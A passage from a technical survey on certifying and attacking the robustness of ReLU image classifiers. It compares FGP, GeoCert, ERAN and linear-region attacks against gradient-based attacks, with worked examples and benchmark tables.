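Like the other proofs so far, this one assumes exact arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports counterexamples in which rounding errors invalidate certificates issued by a formally verified certifier.

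### The running example at three radii

The example network has three neurons, and the query point is the origin, which has label A. The table compares the distance FGP computes for each decision line with the distance GeoCert would compute for the facet on that line.

| Activation pattern | Decision line | Distance to the line | Distance to the facet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle region, −1 < x₁ < 1 | x₂ = 4 | 4 | 4 |
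| Right region, x₁ > 1 | 3x₁ + x₂ = 7 | 2.214 | 2.214 |
| Left region, x₁ < −1 | 3x₁ + x₂ = 1 | 0.316 | 4.123 |
| All three neurons on | 6x₁ + x₂ = 4 | 0.658 | No facet |

No input has the pattern in the last row, because the second and third neurons are never on together. FGP can still open this pattern. When it examines the right region, it finds the third neuron's hyperplane, x₁ = −1, at distance 1 from the origin. The right region has no wall there, but FGP doesn't check this and flips the neuron. GeoCert would never open the pattern, because its optimisation problem for that hyperplane would have no solution.

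At radius 0.9, FGP does the same work as the single-region certificate. The nearest hyperplanes of the middle region are the walls x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1, both at distance 1, so the queue starts empty and FGP returns "robust" after checking one region.

At radius 1.5, both walls are now within range, so FGP opens the right and left regions. The right region's decision line lies beyond the radius. The left region's line passes 0.316 from the origin, but its closest point is in the middle region and is still labelled A. This projection does not show whether the line also comes within 1.5 of the origin inside the left region, so FGP returns "unknown". The correct answer is "robust", since the true radius is 2.214.

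At radius 2.5, the right region's decision line is now within range, and the projection onto it, (2.1, 0.7), is the true nearest label change. If FGP examines the left region's line first, it stops and returns "unknown". If it explores the whole queue, it reaches the right region's line, finds that g = 0 at the projection and returns "not robust".

### Fewer unknown answers

The released tool has an option, off by default, that continues through the queue after an inconclusive decision hyperplane. This can turn "unknown" into "not robust", as at radius 2.5, but not into "robust", because the inconclusive hyperplane might still contain a label change within ε. In the running example, FGP therefore returns "unknown" at every radius from 1 up to 2.214, with or without the option.

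A convex program can settle these cases. At radius 1.5, GeoCert's program for the left decision facet would return a distance of 4.123, and its program for the all-on pattern would have no solution. FGP could then discard both lines and answer "robust" after solving only two programs. Fromherz and colleagues suggest this fallback but don't use it in their experiments.

For images, FGP must also return "unknown" if the projection has a different label but contains pixel values below 0 or above 1. This projection is not a valid adversarial example, but a valid image on the same hyperplane might be one.

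Fromherz and colleagues expected inconclusive projections to be uncommon because random directions in high-dimensional spaces are usually nearly perpendicular. In m dimensions, two random directions are usually within about 1/√m radians of a right angle, or about two degrees for a 784-pixel image. If a decision hyperplane is nearly at right angles to a region's walls, moving q straight towards it barely changes q's position relative to those walls. The distance to the hyperplane is then often close to the distance to the facet. The running example is much less favourable because its left decision line is only 18 degrees from parallel to the wall x₁ = −1. Trained weights are also not random, so the argument makes accurate distances plausible but doesn't guarantee them.

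FGP cannot avoid some unknown answers without calculating the exact distance to the decision boundary. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) considers methods whose certified inputs form a set with flat sides whenever the network is piecewise linear. Inputs exactly ε from a corner of the decision boundary lie on a curve, so no such method can certify every robust input. FGP is one of these methods because it compares ε only with distances to hyperplanes.

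High dimensions make this problem worse. Suppose label B covers the inputs whose d coordinates are all negative, and label A covers the rest, so that B's region has a corner at the origin. In the cube where every coordinate is between 0 and ε, an input has an adversarial example within ε only if it is within ε of that corner. By Leino's volume formula, 79% of the cube is that close in two dimensions, but only 0.25% in ten. FGP would return "unknown" throughout the cube, because each projection moves one coordinate to zero and leaves the others positive, where the label is still A. How much this matters in practice depends on how often test inputs lie near such corners.

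### Lower bounds instead of a fixed radius

A variant of FGP returns a certified lower bound on the robust radius. It keeps hyperplanes in a priority queue, always removes the nearest one, and records the largest distance among those removed so far. When it removes a decision hyperplane, it stops and returns the recorded distance. If the queue empties first, it returns ε.

The record is a valid certificate because FGP has already opened every linear region closer than this distance, and none of them contains a label change that close. The variant has to keep the maximum because the distance can decrease from one removal to the next. GeoCert removes facets from the queue in order of increasing distance, but a newly opened region in FGP can have a hyperplane that passes closer to q than any removed before. In the running example, the variant removes the two walls at distance 1, then the left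 region's decision line at 0.316, and returns 1, which is no better than the single-region certificate.

If the projection onto the last decision hyperplane is a real adversarial example, the bound equals the robust radius. This variant loses some of FGP's parallelism because the released tool requires a batch size of 1 for it.

Fromherz and colleagues compared these bounds with those from Fast-Lin, a fast incomplete verifier that Weng and colleagues introduced in the same paper as Fast-Lip. Fast-Lin encloses each uncertain ReLU between two parallel lines. The networks were large enough that FGP rarely finished within its 60-second limit, while Fast-Lin always took less than two seconds. FGP had the higher average bound on every network. The median ratio of Fast-Lin's bound to FGP's ranged from 4% to 69% across the networks.

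FGP found the exact radius in four cases. Three were on a Fashion-MNIST network with four layers of 500 neurons, where Fast-Lin's bounds were 4% to 15% of the true value. The fourth was on a network with three layers of 1,000 neurons, where Fast-Lin's bound was 0.8% of the true value. Four images are too few to show how loose Fast-Lin's bounds typically are, and FGP had at least thirty times as long to compute its bounds.

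### Verified robust accuracy

Verified robust accuracy (VRA) accounts for cases that a verifier leaves undecided. It is the fraction of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a chosen radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call it certified robust accuracy and describe it as a lower bound on the network's true robust accuracy. If the verifier times out or returns "unknown", the input counts against the network even if it is robust.

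Fromherz and colleagues obtained an upper bound on VRA with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly steps in a direction that increases the loss and moves back into the allowed ball whenever it leaves. They ran 1,000 steps on each correctly classified image that every verifier had left undecided. If the attack failed, they counted the image as possibly robust. The gap between the two bounds is the most VRA that a better verifier could add.

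### The ℓ2 comparison

The main experiment ran each method on the same 100 test images, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and a limit of 120 seconds per image. Many verifiers, including ERAN and Marabou, do not support ℓ2 distance, so the experiment compared the method with GeoCert and the MIP verifier. The first group of MNIST networks was adversarially trained at a radius of 2.5, ten times the radius tested, so that more images would be robust.

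On the network with three layers of 20 neurons, the median time was 0.012 seconds for FGP, 10.99 for GeoCert and 97.02 for MIP. FGP was about 900 times faster than GeoCert and 8,000 times faster than MIP. Its VRA on this network was within two percentage points of the upper bound, so unknown answers lowered it by at most two points.

FGP was two to three orders of magnitude faster than GeoCert throughout this group, and rarely returned "unknown" on an image that GeoCert could decide within the time limit. It also had the highest VRA, because GeoCert and MIP timed out on more images than FGP left undecided due to inconclusive projections. An incomplete method can therefore certify more images than an exact one when the time limit is short.

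Some searches timed out after two minutes on the networks with nine layers of 20 neurons and three layers of 40, which have only 180 and 120 hidden neurons. Replacing the convex programs makes each region much faster to process, but there can still be too many regions to search. The timeouts are an important part of the result because the median times don't show how long the slowest images took.

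MIP was faster than GeoCert in all the tests that Jordan and colleagues ran, but much slower in these tests. The small fixed radius probably favours region search, because relatively few regions lie within 0.25 of an image. The networks, training methods and number of labels also differed, so neither result shows which of the two exact methods is faster in general.

LayerCert was up to about ten times faster than GeoCert in its own experiments, while FGP was two to four orders of magnitude faster than GeoCert. Fromherz and colleagues cite this difference but report no direct test against LayerCert. They also estimated that randomised smoothing takes about 4.5 seconds per image with 100,000 samples. That method adds random noise to an input many times and takes a majority vote over the network's predictions, which gives a probabilistic guarantee for the voting classifier rather than a proof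 about the original network.

### Networks trained for verifiability

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the data but may leave many neuron walls close by, and FGP has to cross all the walls within ε. Fromherz and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained with the maximum margin regulariser of Croce and colleagues, which pushes both the neuron walls and the decision boundary away from the data. They set both target distances to 2.5 and moved 100 neuron hyperplanes and nine decision hyperplanes at each step.

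On these networks, FGP could handle hundreds or thousands of neurons and tens of layers. GeoCert also became faster, but FGP was still more than 1,000 times faster. MIP timed out on almost every image.

For its convolutional networks, the FGP paper used the ReLU-stability training of Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, which allowed stronger regularisation. The networks had two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 100 neurons, with several thousand hidden neurons in total. FGP verified them faster than some of the smaller, less regularised networks. However, the stronger regularisation lowered their accuracy, so the faster verification came partly from accepting a less accurate classifier. These results do not show that FGP could verify ordinary networks of the same size.

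### The ℓ∞ comparison with ERAN

Changing the distance formula and the projection adapts FGP to another norm. Fromherz and colleagues tested an ℓ∞ version at a radius of 0.01, again on 100 images with a 120-second limit. They compared it with GeoCert and ERAN. ERAN first applies a linear relaxation similar to CROWN's, then calls an exact solver if the result is inconclusive.

Each table entry gives the median time in seconds, followed by the number of images with each result: robust (R), not robust (N), unknown (U) or timed out (T). Zero counts of U and T are omitted. The two Fashion-MNIST networks had maximum margin training, and the MNIST networks had adversarial training.

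| Network | FGP | ERAN | GeoCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 of 20 | 0.004; 94 R, 0 N, 6 U | 0.017; 95 R, 5 N | 0.360; 95 R, 5 N |
| MNIST, 6 of 20 | 0.016; 95 R, 0 N, 4 U, 1 T | 0.054; 97 R, 3 N | 0.988; 97 R, 3 N |
| MNIST, 9 of 20 | 0.021; 84 R, 4 N, 8 U, 4 T | 0.080; 92 R, 8 N | 2.799; 89 R, 8 N, 3 T |
| MNIST, 3 of 40 | 0.094; 91 R, 2 N, 5 U, 2 T | 0.040; 96 R, 4 N | 2.843; 94 R, 4 N, 2 T |
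| Fashion-MNIST, 6 of 100 | 0.012; 85 R, 7 N, 8 U | 0.982; 91 R, 9 N | 0.750; 91 R, 9 N |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 of 100 | 0.021; 92 R, 1 N, 7 U | 2.104; 94 R, 6 N | 1.308; 93 R, 6 N, 1 T |

FGP was 30 to 133 times faster than GeoCert. It was about four times faster than ERAN on the three MNIST networks with layers of 20 neurons and 80 to 100 times faster on the Fashion-MNIST networks, but it took more than twice as long as ERAN on the MNIST network with layers of 40. ERAN gained less from maximum margin training than the geometric methods did.

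ERAN decided all 600 cases, finding 565 robust and 35 not robust. FGP certified 541 of the robust cases, or 96%, but found adversarial examples for only 14 of the 35 that were not robust. It left 38 cases unknown and timed out on seven. ERAN looks like the better choice for the MNIST networks, since it always reached an answer and its median times were under a tenth of a second.

FGP has difficulty finding adversarial examples in ℓ∞ because a hyperplane can have many points nearest to q, whereas in ℓ2 it has exactly one. This happens when a coordinate has zero weight, since it can change by any amount up to the distance from q to the hyperplane without moving the point off the hyperplane. Some of these nearest points may have another label while others keep q's label. FGP chooses one arbitrarily and returns "unknown" if it has q's label.

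### Certificates from a single forward pass

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021), which shares two authors with the FGP paper, lists FGP among the verifiers that take several orders of magnitude longer than running the network once. Its alternative is to train a network to have a small Lipschitz constant over the whole input space, so that dividing the margin by this constant gives a useful certificate with almost no extra computation. This method reached a VRA of 63% on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, more than six times the radius in FGP's main experiment.

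Later networks of this kind are much larger. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report a VRA of 81.7% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), and an accuracy of 92.7% on unchanged images, using additional generated training images. On ImageNet, a network with two billion parameters has a VRA of 41.2% at the same radius and an accuracy of 57.0%. These methods require a specially designed and trained network, whereas FGP can check an existing ReLU network if few enough linear regions lie within the radius.

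## Region search as an attack, compared with gradient-based attacks

GeoCert and related methods spend most of their computation proving that no label change is closer than the one they report, because the proof has to cover every linear region within that distance. Croce and Hein's attack omits this proof. It solves the same kind of convex program as GeoCert but only in a sample of the regions, so it works on networks far too large for an exact search. Most other attacks follow gradients instead of searching regions. Like any attack, Croce and Hein's gives only an upper bound on the robust radius.

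### How gradient-based attacks work

A gradient-based attack computes the slope of a loss or margin with respect to the input, moves the input in the direction that makes a label change more likely, and repeats. Back-propagation gives the slope along every input coordinate in one forward and one backward pass. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides these attacks into fixed-budget attacks, which look for the worst misclassification within a given distance, and minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that alters the label.

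Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a fixed-budget attack. If J is a loss that is large when the network mislabels its input, each step is

δ ← Π(δ + η∇J(q + δ)).

Here η is the step size, and Π projects the change back onto the set of changes that have size at most ε and leave a valid image. For ℓ∞ distance, PGD usually replaces each entry of the gradient with its sign, so that every pixel moves by the same amount. The result depends on the starting point, so users often run PGD from many random starts. Each run tests one radius and does not minimize the size of the change.

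The Carlini–Wagner attack belongs to the minimum-norm family. It drops the limit ε and minimises

‖δ‖ + λG(q + δ),

where G is positive while the label stays the same and zero once it has changed. If λ is too small, the minimum is at δ = 0 and the label never changes, so the attack uses a binary search to find a suitable value. Jordan and colleagues point out that this search makes the attack several times slower than PGD. They add that once the input has crossed the decision boundary, the attack can take many steps back towards q unless the step size is well tuned.

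DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in 2016, has no step size to tune. At the current point x, it replaces each margin with its linear approximation and projects x onto the nearest hyperplane where an approximation is zero. For a margin g, the ℓ2 step is

x ← x − (g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖₂²)∇g(x).

DeepFool then computes new approximations at the new point, and stops when the label changes.

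In a ReLU network, the linear approximation at x is the affine formula of x's linear region, extended to the whole input space. DeepFool's first step therefore has length d_D, the distance used in the single-region certificate. If that certificate is exact, the step ends at the nearest label change. Otherwise, the formula may be wrong where the step ends, and DeepFool has to continue from there.

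In the running example, DeepFool misses the nearest label change. It starts at (−1.2, 0) in the left region, and the margin at this point is 1 − 3x₁ − x₂ = 4.6. Projecting onto the line where this formula is zero gives (0.18, 0.46), which is in the middle region. The margin at that point is 4 − x₂ = 3.54, so the label is still A, and the next step goes straight up to (0.18, 4), on the decision boundary. This is 4.23 from the starting point, but the nearest label change, at (1.98, 1.06) in the right region, is only 3.35 away.

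### What the slope misses

At the origin in the running example, the slope also points straight up, so DeepFool reaches (0, 4) in one step. The Carlini–Wagner attack either stays at the origin or climbs to the same point. It climbs only if λ is greater than 1, because each unit of upward movement adds 1 to the size of the change and reduces the penalty by λ. No value of λ makes it move sideways. Both attacks report a distance of 4, which is 81% more than the true radius of 2.214.

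PGD with a radius of 2.5 moves straight up to (0, 2.5), where the margin is still 1.5. Every further step leaves the allowed disc, and the projection returns PGD to the same point. It finds no adversarial example, although the one at (2.1, 0.7) is within the radius. Changing the step size does not help, because x₁ never changes.

A random start can solve the problem. From any start with x₁ > 1, PGD moves in the direction (3, 1) and ends near (2.37, 0.79), where the margin is −0.91 and the label is B. About a quarter of the disc satisfies x₁ > 1. With small steps, starts anywhere else end at (0, 2.5), so ten uniformly random starts all fail about one time in twenty.

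The slope gives only the margin's rate of change under the current formula. The inequalities of the linear region define where that formula applies. In the left region, they rule out the false label change at (0.3, 0.1). In the right region, a quadratic program with the region's formula and inequalities returns the exact answer, (2.1, 0.7), from any starting point.

### Sampling linear regions

The attack by Croce and Hein first solves this program in q's own linear region and then proceeds as follows.

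1. Take an adversarial example from DeepFool and bisect the line back to q to find where the label changes. Record its distance from q as u.
2. Choose a random point near the best example so far, and compute the affine formula and inequalities of its linear region.
3. Find the nearest label change to q within that region. If it is closer than u, make it the new best example and lower u.
4. Return to step 2 until the attack has used its allowance of random points.

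Step 3 takes one quadratic program for each rival label.

Sampling near the best example makes sense because the decision boundary continues from one region into the next, so a closer part of it may be nearby. Croce and Hein found it impractical to move directly into the neighbouring region instead, because the solution usually lies where several walls meet. Up to 2ᵏ regions can touch a point where k walls meet, and the attack would have to check them all, possibly without finding anything closer.

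To avoid getting stuck, the attack keeps ten adversarial examples, which can be up to 1.5 times as far from q as the best one. It samples around all of them before concentrating on the best. It chooses each sample's direction and distance separately and uniformly, because points spread evenly through a high-dimensional ball nearly all lie close to its surface. With the published settings, the attack examines at most 1,531 regions per image. In the running example, it would start from (0, 4), and about a quarter of its first samples would land in the right region, where one sample is enough to find the exact radius.

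Croce and Hein tested the attack on two small MNIST networks, one with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons and the other with hidden layers of 50 and 15. They used MIP to compute exact ℓ2 distances for 50 test images. The table shows each attack's distance divided by the exact distance. L-BFGS is an early attack named after its optimisation method.

| Attack | One hidden layer, mean | One hidden layer, maximum | Two hidden layers, mean | Two hidden layers, maximum |
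|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-region attack | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.027 | 1.455 | 1.069 | 1.452 |
| L-BFGS | 1.275 | 2.294 | 1.018 | 1.346 |
| DeepFool | 1.123 | 1.606 | 1.143 | 1.595 |

The linear-region attack found the exact minimum every time, in about two seconds per image on the first network and under half a second on the second. MIP took more than 1,000 seconds per image, although Croce and Hein warn that their own implementation may have been slow. The other attacks had uneven errors. Even in the two cases with the lowest averages (1.027 and 1.018), about 30% of the distances were noticeably too large.

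The linear-region attack also did well on 18 larger networks, with 1,024 to 10,240 hidden neurons, though Croce and Hein could only compare it with other attacks there. On 16 of these networks, Carlini–Wagner's average distance was 1.3% to 9.0% larger than the linear-region attack's. Carlini–Wagner did much better on some images. For one image on an adversarially trained ten-layer network, it found an adversarial example at 27% of the distance that the linear-region attack reported. On the same network, it found no adversarial example for 61 of 500 images.

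More sampling can improve a poor result, but slowly. Croce and Hein ran their attack seven times on 79 images for which Carlini–Wagner had found an example more than 5% closer, starting each run from the previous result. By the end, their attack had found a closer example than Carlini–Wagner's for 24 of the images.

### Reaching millions of neurons

The 2018 version stored every inequality in a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per input coordinate. For a network with 2,883,593 neurons and 3,072 inputs, this matrix would take up about 35 gigabytes. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, attacked a network of this size without storing the matrix.

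The attack's solver only needs to multiply a matrix and its transpose by vectors. The matrix contains each neuron's slopes with respect to the input, so forward and backward passes through the network can compute both products. The attack therefore needs little more memory than the network itself and can run entirely on a GPU.

The solver works on the dual of the quadratic program, which assigns a non-negative weight to each inequality. Any choice of weights gives a lower bound on the distance from q to a label change in the region, and the solver adjusts the weights to raise this bound. Once the bound exceeds u, the region cannot contain a better example, so the attack can abandon it early. Otherwise, the solver stops after 500 iterations with an approximate solution. If that point still has q's label, the attack searches slightly farther along the line from q through the point for a label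 change. According to Croce and colleagues, the new version was more than 1,000 times faster.

The sampling also changed. The attack now starts from training images with other labels, so it no longer depends on DeepFool, and it examines up to 400 or 500 regions from each start. It skips activation patterns it has already seen and favours samples on the side of the best example that faces q. To choose how far to move, it multiplies the current distance by X⁶ or X⁹, where X is a random number between 0 and 1. With X⁶, half of the moves are shorter than 1.6% of the current distance.

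### Robustness that gradient attacks overestimated

The largest differences appeared on an MNIST network that was adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes. The table gives its estimated robust accuracy against ℓ2 changes, which is the percentage of 500 test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the attack finds no adversarial example within the radius. A lower figure therefore means a stronger attack.

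| ℓ2 radius | DeepFool | PGD, 1 start | Carlini–Wagner | PGD, 10,000 starts | Linear-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 94.8% | 92.4% | 88.8% | 87.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 93.2% | 88.6% | 77.6% | 74.8% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 91.8% | 81.2% | 64.4% | 53.6% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 90.4% | 75.8% | 53.8% | 24.8% | 0.4% |

At radius 2.0, the gradient-based attacks find no adversarial examples for more than half of the images, but the linear-region attack finds them for nearly all of the images. An earlier evaluation of this network had combined the best results of 11 attacks, and 35% of the images still appeared robust at radius 1.5.

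Most other differences were smaller. On an MNIST network trained against ℓ2 changes, PGD with 10,000 starts was the stronger attack at radius 2.5, leaving a robust accuracy of 36.6% versus 41.6% for the linear-region attack. On traffic signs, the linear-region attack was best or tied for best in all 15 comparisons, with a lead of at most 4.2 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, it was never more than 1.4 points behind the best attack. Over all three datasets, it was at most 5 points behind, while every other attack was at least 50 points behind in some case.

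Networks trained for provable robustness showed a similar pattern. One MNIST network was trained with both adversarial training and the maximum margin regulariser, which enlarges linear regions. At an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, PGD with 10,000 starts reduced its accuracy to 27.0%, and the linear-region attack reduced it to 4.8%.

On the networks with 2,883,593 neurons, the linear-region attack performed about as well as PGD with 1,000 starts. Their estimates differed by at most one percentage point in nine of ten comparisons. In the tenth, the linear-region attack did better by three points, a difference of three images out of 100. The attack can therefore run on networks of this size, but these results don't show a clear advantage over PGD there.

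The linear-region attack takes considerably more computation. For 500 images and a CIFAR-10 network with 375,000 neurons, DeepFool took less than a minute on one GPU and Carlini–Wagner took 55 hours. PGD with 10,000 starts took 18 hours for each radius. The linear-region attack took 150 hours, or 18 minutes per image, but it covered all radii at once. Searching fewer regions may sometimes be enough, since on one traffic-sign network the results hardly changed after about 15 regions.

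### Masked gradients and step sizes

Gradient masking occurs when the slope is zero or misleading even though an adversarial example is close. Very large scores can cause it. If the margin in the running example were 100 times larger everywhere, every input would keep its label, but the margin at the origin would be 400. For the cross-entropy loss, which PGD commonly uses, the slope would contain the factor 1/(1 + e⁴⁰⁰), or about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so PGD would not move.

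Rescaling does not affect the linear-region attack, because it leaves the decision hyperplanes in place. It does not change DeepFool's step either, because DeepFool divides the margin by the margin's slope. Sampling also helps when the slope is misleading, as it is at the origin, because it lets the attack try formulas from other regions.

The linear-region attack still uses the network's gradients, which its solver computes by back-propagation. It also requires the network to be affine on each region. The largest networks rescaled each image by its own standard deviation, which is not an affine operation, so Croce and colleagues had to replace the standard deviation with a constant before attacking them. A defence built around a different non-affine operation might prevent the attack altogether.

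Step size is another possible source of error in gradient-based attacks. If steps are too small, the attack may run out of iterations before it reaches the boundary, and if they are too large, it may jump past a good solution. The linear-region attack solves an optimization problem in each region instead, so it needs no step size. It still has sampling settings, but Croce and colleagues found similar results on MNIST for exponents of X from 3 to 9, and much worse results only for an exponent of 1.

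Croce and colleagues observed that gradient-based ℓ2 attacks did especially badly on networks trained against ℓ∞ changes, but did not establish why. Masked gradients are one possible cause. The settings may also have contributed, since PGD always took 40 steps, each a quarter of the radius, and better-tuned steps might have narrowed the gap.

### What a failed search means

A failed attack shows only that the points it tried have the original label. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) describes the difference between attack and proof in terms of complexity. Deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given ℓ∞ distance is NP-complete, but a single forward pass can confirm one that an attack has found. Deciding that none exists is coNP-complete, and no known form of proof is both short and quick to check for every network.

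If the dual bound for a region exceeds u, the linear-region attack can rule out any label change closer than u in that region, apart from possible rounding errors. Ruling out some regions does not establish a lower bound on the robust radius, because a closer label change may lie in a region the attack never sampled, or in one where the solver stopped before its bound reached u. On the two small networks, the attack found the exact radius for all 50 images, but only the MIP results prove that these radii are exact.

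A completed GeoCert search within ε proves that no adversarial example exists there, because it checks every way out of the regions it opens.

### How far attacks fall short of exact distances

Fifty images are too few to show how often an attack makes a large error. The traffic-sign network with large linear regions provides a much bigger sample, because the single-region certificate gives the exact ℓ2 radius for 12,596 of 12,630 test images. Croce and colleagues compared these radii with Carlini–Wagner's distances, which were at least 10% too large for 2,330 images (18.5%), at least 20% too large for 1,145 (9.1%), and 235% too large in the worst case. The attack took 16,327 seconds. The geometric method took 1,701 seconds and also provided proofs, but its speed depends on the network's special training.

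The 31.6% gap that Jordan and colleagues measured with GeoCert means that the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack was about 46% too large, whereas the average errors in the 50-image comparison were 3% and 7%. Jordan and colleagues do not report the attack's settings, so poor tuning could explain part of the difference.

Combining attacks reduces the error. Marro and Lombardi ran six attacks, including PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, plus random noise. For each image, they kept the nearest adversarial example found by any of the seven methods and compared its ℓ∞ distance with the exact distance from MIP. They used about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and nine small networks per dataset.

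The combined attacks overestimated the distance by an average of 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. A faster version had average errors of 4.65% and 2.04%. The slower version's error was less than 1/255, the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image, for 80% of the MNIST results and 98% of the CIFAR-10 results. The faster version ran in about eight hours on a desktop computer. The slower version and the exact calculations together took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

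These averages may be too favourable. Marro and Lombardi left out cases in which MIP did not find the exact distance, about 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10, and the attacks may have done worse on those. The networks had only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and the CIFAR-10 networks classified at most 56% of unchanged images correctly. The results therefore indicate little about how accurate the same attacks are on large, modern classifiers.

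Marro and Lombardi also found that the errors were predictable. A straight-line fit between attack distances and exact distances explained more than 99% of the variation on average, so a user could correct the attack's result to better estimate the radius. The corrected distance is still not a certificate, because the error on an individual image can be much larger than the fit predicts.

Attacks can also be used as a defence. The Counter-Attack method searches around each incoming input and flags it if it finds a label change within ε. Suppose someone has altered a normal image by at most ε to change its label. The original image lies within ε of the altered one and has a different label, so an exact search is certain to flag the altered image. An attack that overestimates the distance to the nearest label change may miss it. Exact region search could be used for this defence on networks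 small enough to search quickly.

### Current attacks on large networks

Recent benchmarks cover much larger networks, but they have no exact distances to compare with. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, giving each the same limit on forward and backward passes. Only a few attacks clearly outperformed the rest. Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results, and the team also found five programming errors in the code. Many implementations returned the last example they found instead of the closest.

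An attack's benchmark score compares its distances with the smallest distance that any attack in the benchmark found for each image. An attack that always matches this smallest distance gets a perfect score, even when a closer adversarial example exists. If every attack returned 4 for the origin in the running example, 4 would count as the correct answer.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of score to choose combinations of minimum-norm attacks. It compares them on 13 defended networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that a leading robustness leaderboard uses. For ℓ2 distance, the chosen combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 networks with a limit of 4,000 forward and backward passes, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. For ℓ∞ distance, it matched or beat AutoAttack on up to ten networks. For ℓ1 distance, it did so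 on eight with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000.

These results show that a standard evaluation can miss closer adversarial examples that other attacks find. Scionis and colleagues note that one cannot tell from AutoAttack's results alone whether a defence is strong or the attack is weak. Their combinations come closer to the best known distances, but no one knows how far those distances are from the true robust radii of networks this large.

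## Region search for controllers, nearest-neighbour classifiers and polynomial networks

GeoCert, LayerCert and FGP move from one linear region to the next in search of a label change. The same kind of search can check other properties of a ReLU network, because a property that is hard to check for the whole network is often easy to check within one region, where the network is affine. It also works for classifiers that are not neural networks if their input space divides into convex pieces with flat sides. Polynomial networks have curved decision boundaries, so finding the nearest label change requires a different kind of calculation.

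### Visiting every linear region in an area

*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) introduces polytope traversal, a method that visits every linear region overlapping a chosen convex area, such as a box around an input. It starts in the input's region, visits that region's neighbours, then their neighbours, and stops when no unvisited region overlaps the area. In each region, it uses the region's affine formula to check the property being verified. The paper proves that the traversal misses no region, so a property that holds in every visited region holds throughout the area.

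Monotonicity is one such property. A lender might require that a predicted risk of default never falls as a customer's debt rises. Within one linear region, the sign of a single coefficient shows whether this holds. In the running example, the slope of the margin g along x₁ is −3 where x₁ < −1, 0 where −1 < x₁ < 1, and −3 where x₁ > 1, both above and below the line x₂ = −10. Since g is continuous and none of these six coefficients is positive, g never increases with x₁ anywhere in the plane.

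The traversal can also find the range of a network's output by solving two linear programs per region. It can instead find the nearest label change, shrinking the search area whenever it finds a closer one. It visits regions in order of the number of walls crossed, not distance, so stopping early gives only an upper bound on the robust radius, while GeoCert would also give a lower bound.

For classifiers with several labels, Xu and colleagues search each region for the input that minimises the probability of the correct label. Their formulation maximises a convex function, so a solver can stop at a local maximum that is not the highest. They wrongly say that the solver will find the optimum in each region because the function is convex. Robustness checks don't need this step, because one linear program per rival label is enough to find any label change in a region.

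To find a region's neighbours, the traversal flips one neuron at a time and uses a linear program to check whether any input satisfies the new inequalities. Like GeoCert, it first discards neurons whose hyperplanes don't cross the area. In deeper networks, it goes layer by layer through the same tree of regions as LayerCert.

Xu and colleagues tested 50 MNIST images on a normally trained network with hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01, the traversal found adversarial examples for 11 images and proved the other 39 robust. At 0.05, many images had an adversarial example in their own linear region, but for some others the traversal visited more than 10,000 regions before finding one.

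### Removing redundant inequalities and flipping neurons

Vincent and Schwager (2020), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, developed a similar search for robots and aircraft. RPM lists the linear regions in a chosen set of inputs, along with the affine formula for each. It removes redundant inequalities before it crosses any wall. To test the inequality aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, it solves

maximise aᵢ·x subject to all the other inequalities.

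If the maximum is at most bᵢ, the other inequalities imply this one, and RPM can drop it. RPM has to remove duplicates first, because each of two identical inequalities would make the other look redundant. A quick bounding-box test identifies about 90% of the redundant inequalities, so RPM needs linear programs only for the rest.

In the right region of the running example, the constraint x₁ ≥ 1 makes x₁ ≥ −1 redundant. RPM therefore never explores the activation pattern with all three neurons on, which no input can produce, whereas FGP does.

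Crossing a wall usually flips one neuron, but Vincent and Schwager found that exceptions are common in practice. Suppose one neuron has the value x before its ReLU, and a neuron in the next layer, with no bias, has the value ReLU(x) before its own. When x is negative, the second neuron's value is zero and its inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. When x becomes positive, both neurons switch on. Flipping only the first would give the conditions x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, which hold only at the single point x = 0 instead of over a region.

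At each wall, RPM therefore checks the neurons whose hyperplane contains the wall and those whose value is zero throughout the current region. It recomputes their inequalities layer by layer, turns off any whose new value is zero everywhere in the next region, and flips the rest. All other neurons keep their state, because their values are continuous and nonzero somewhere on the wall. The check is fast even for networks with tens of thousands of neurons.

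### Reachable sets for learned controllers

The forward reachable set of a group of inputs contains every output the network can produce from them. The backward reachable set of a group of outputs contains every input that leads to one of them. If a linear region has the formula Cx + d, its share of the backward reachable set of the outputs with Ay ≤ b consists of the points in the region that satisfy

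A(Cx + d) ≤ b.

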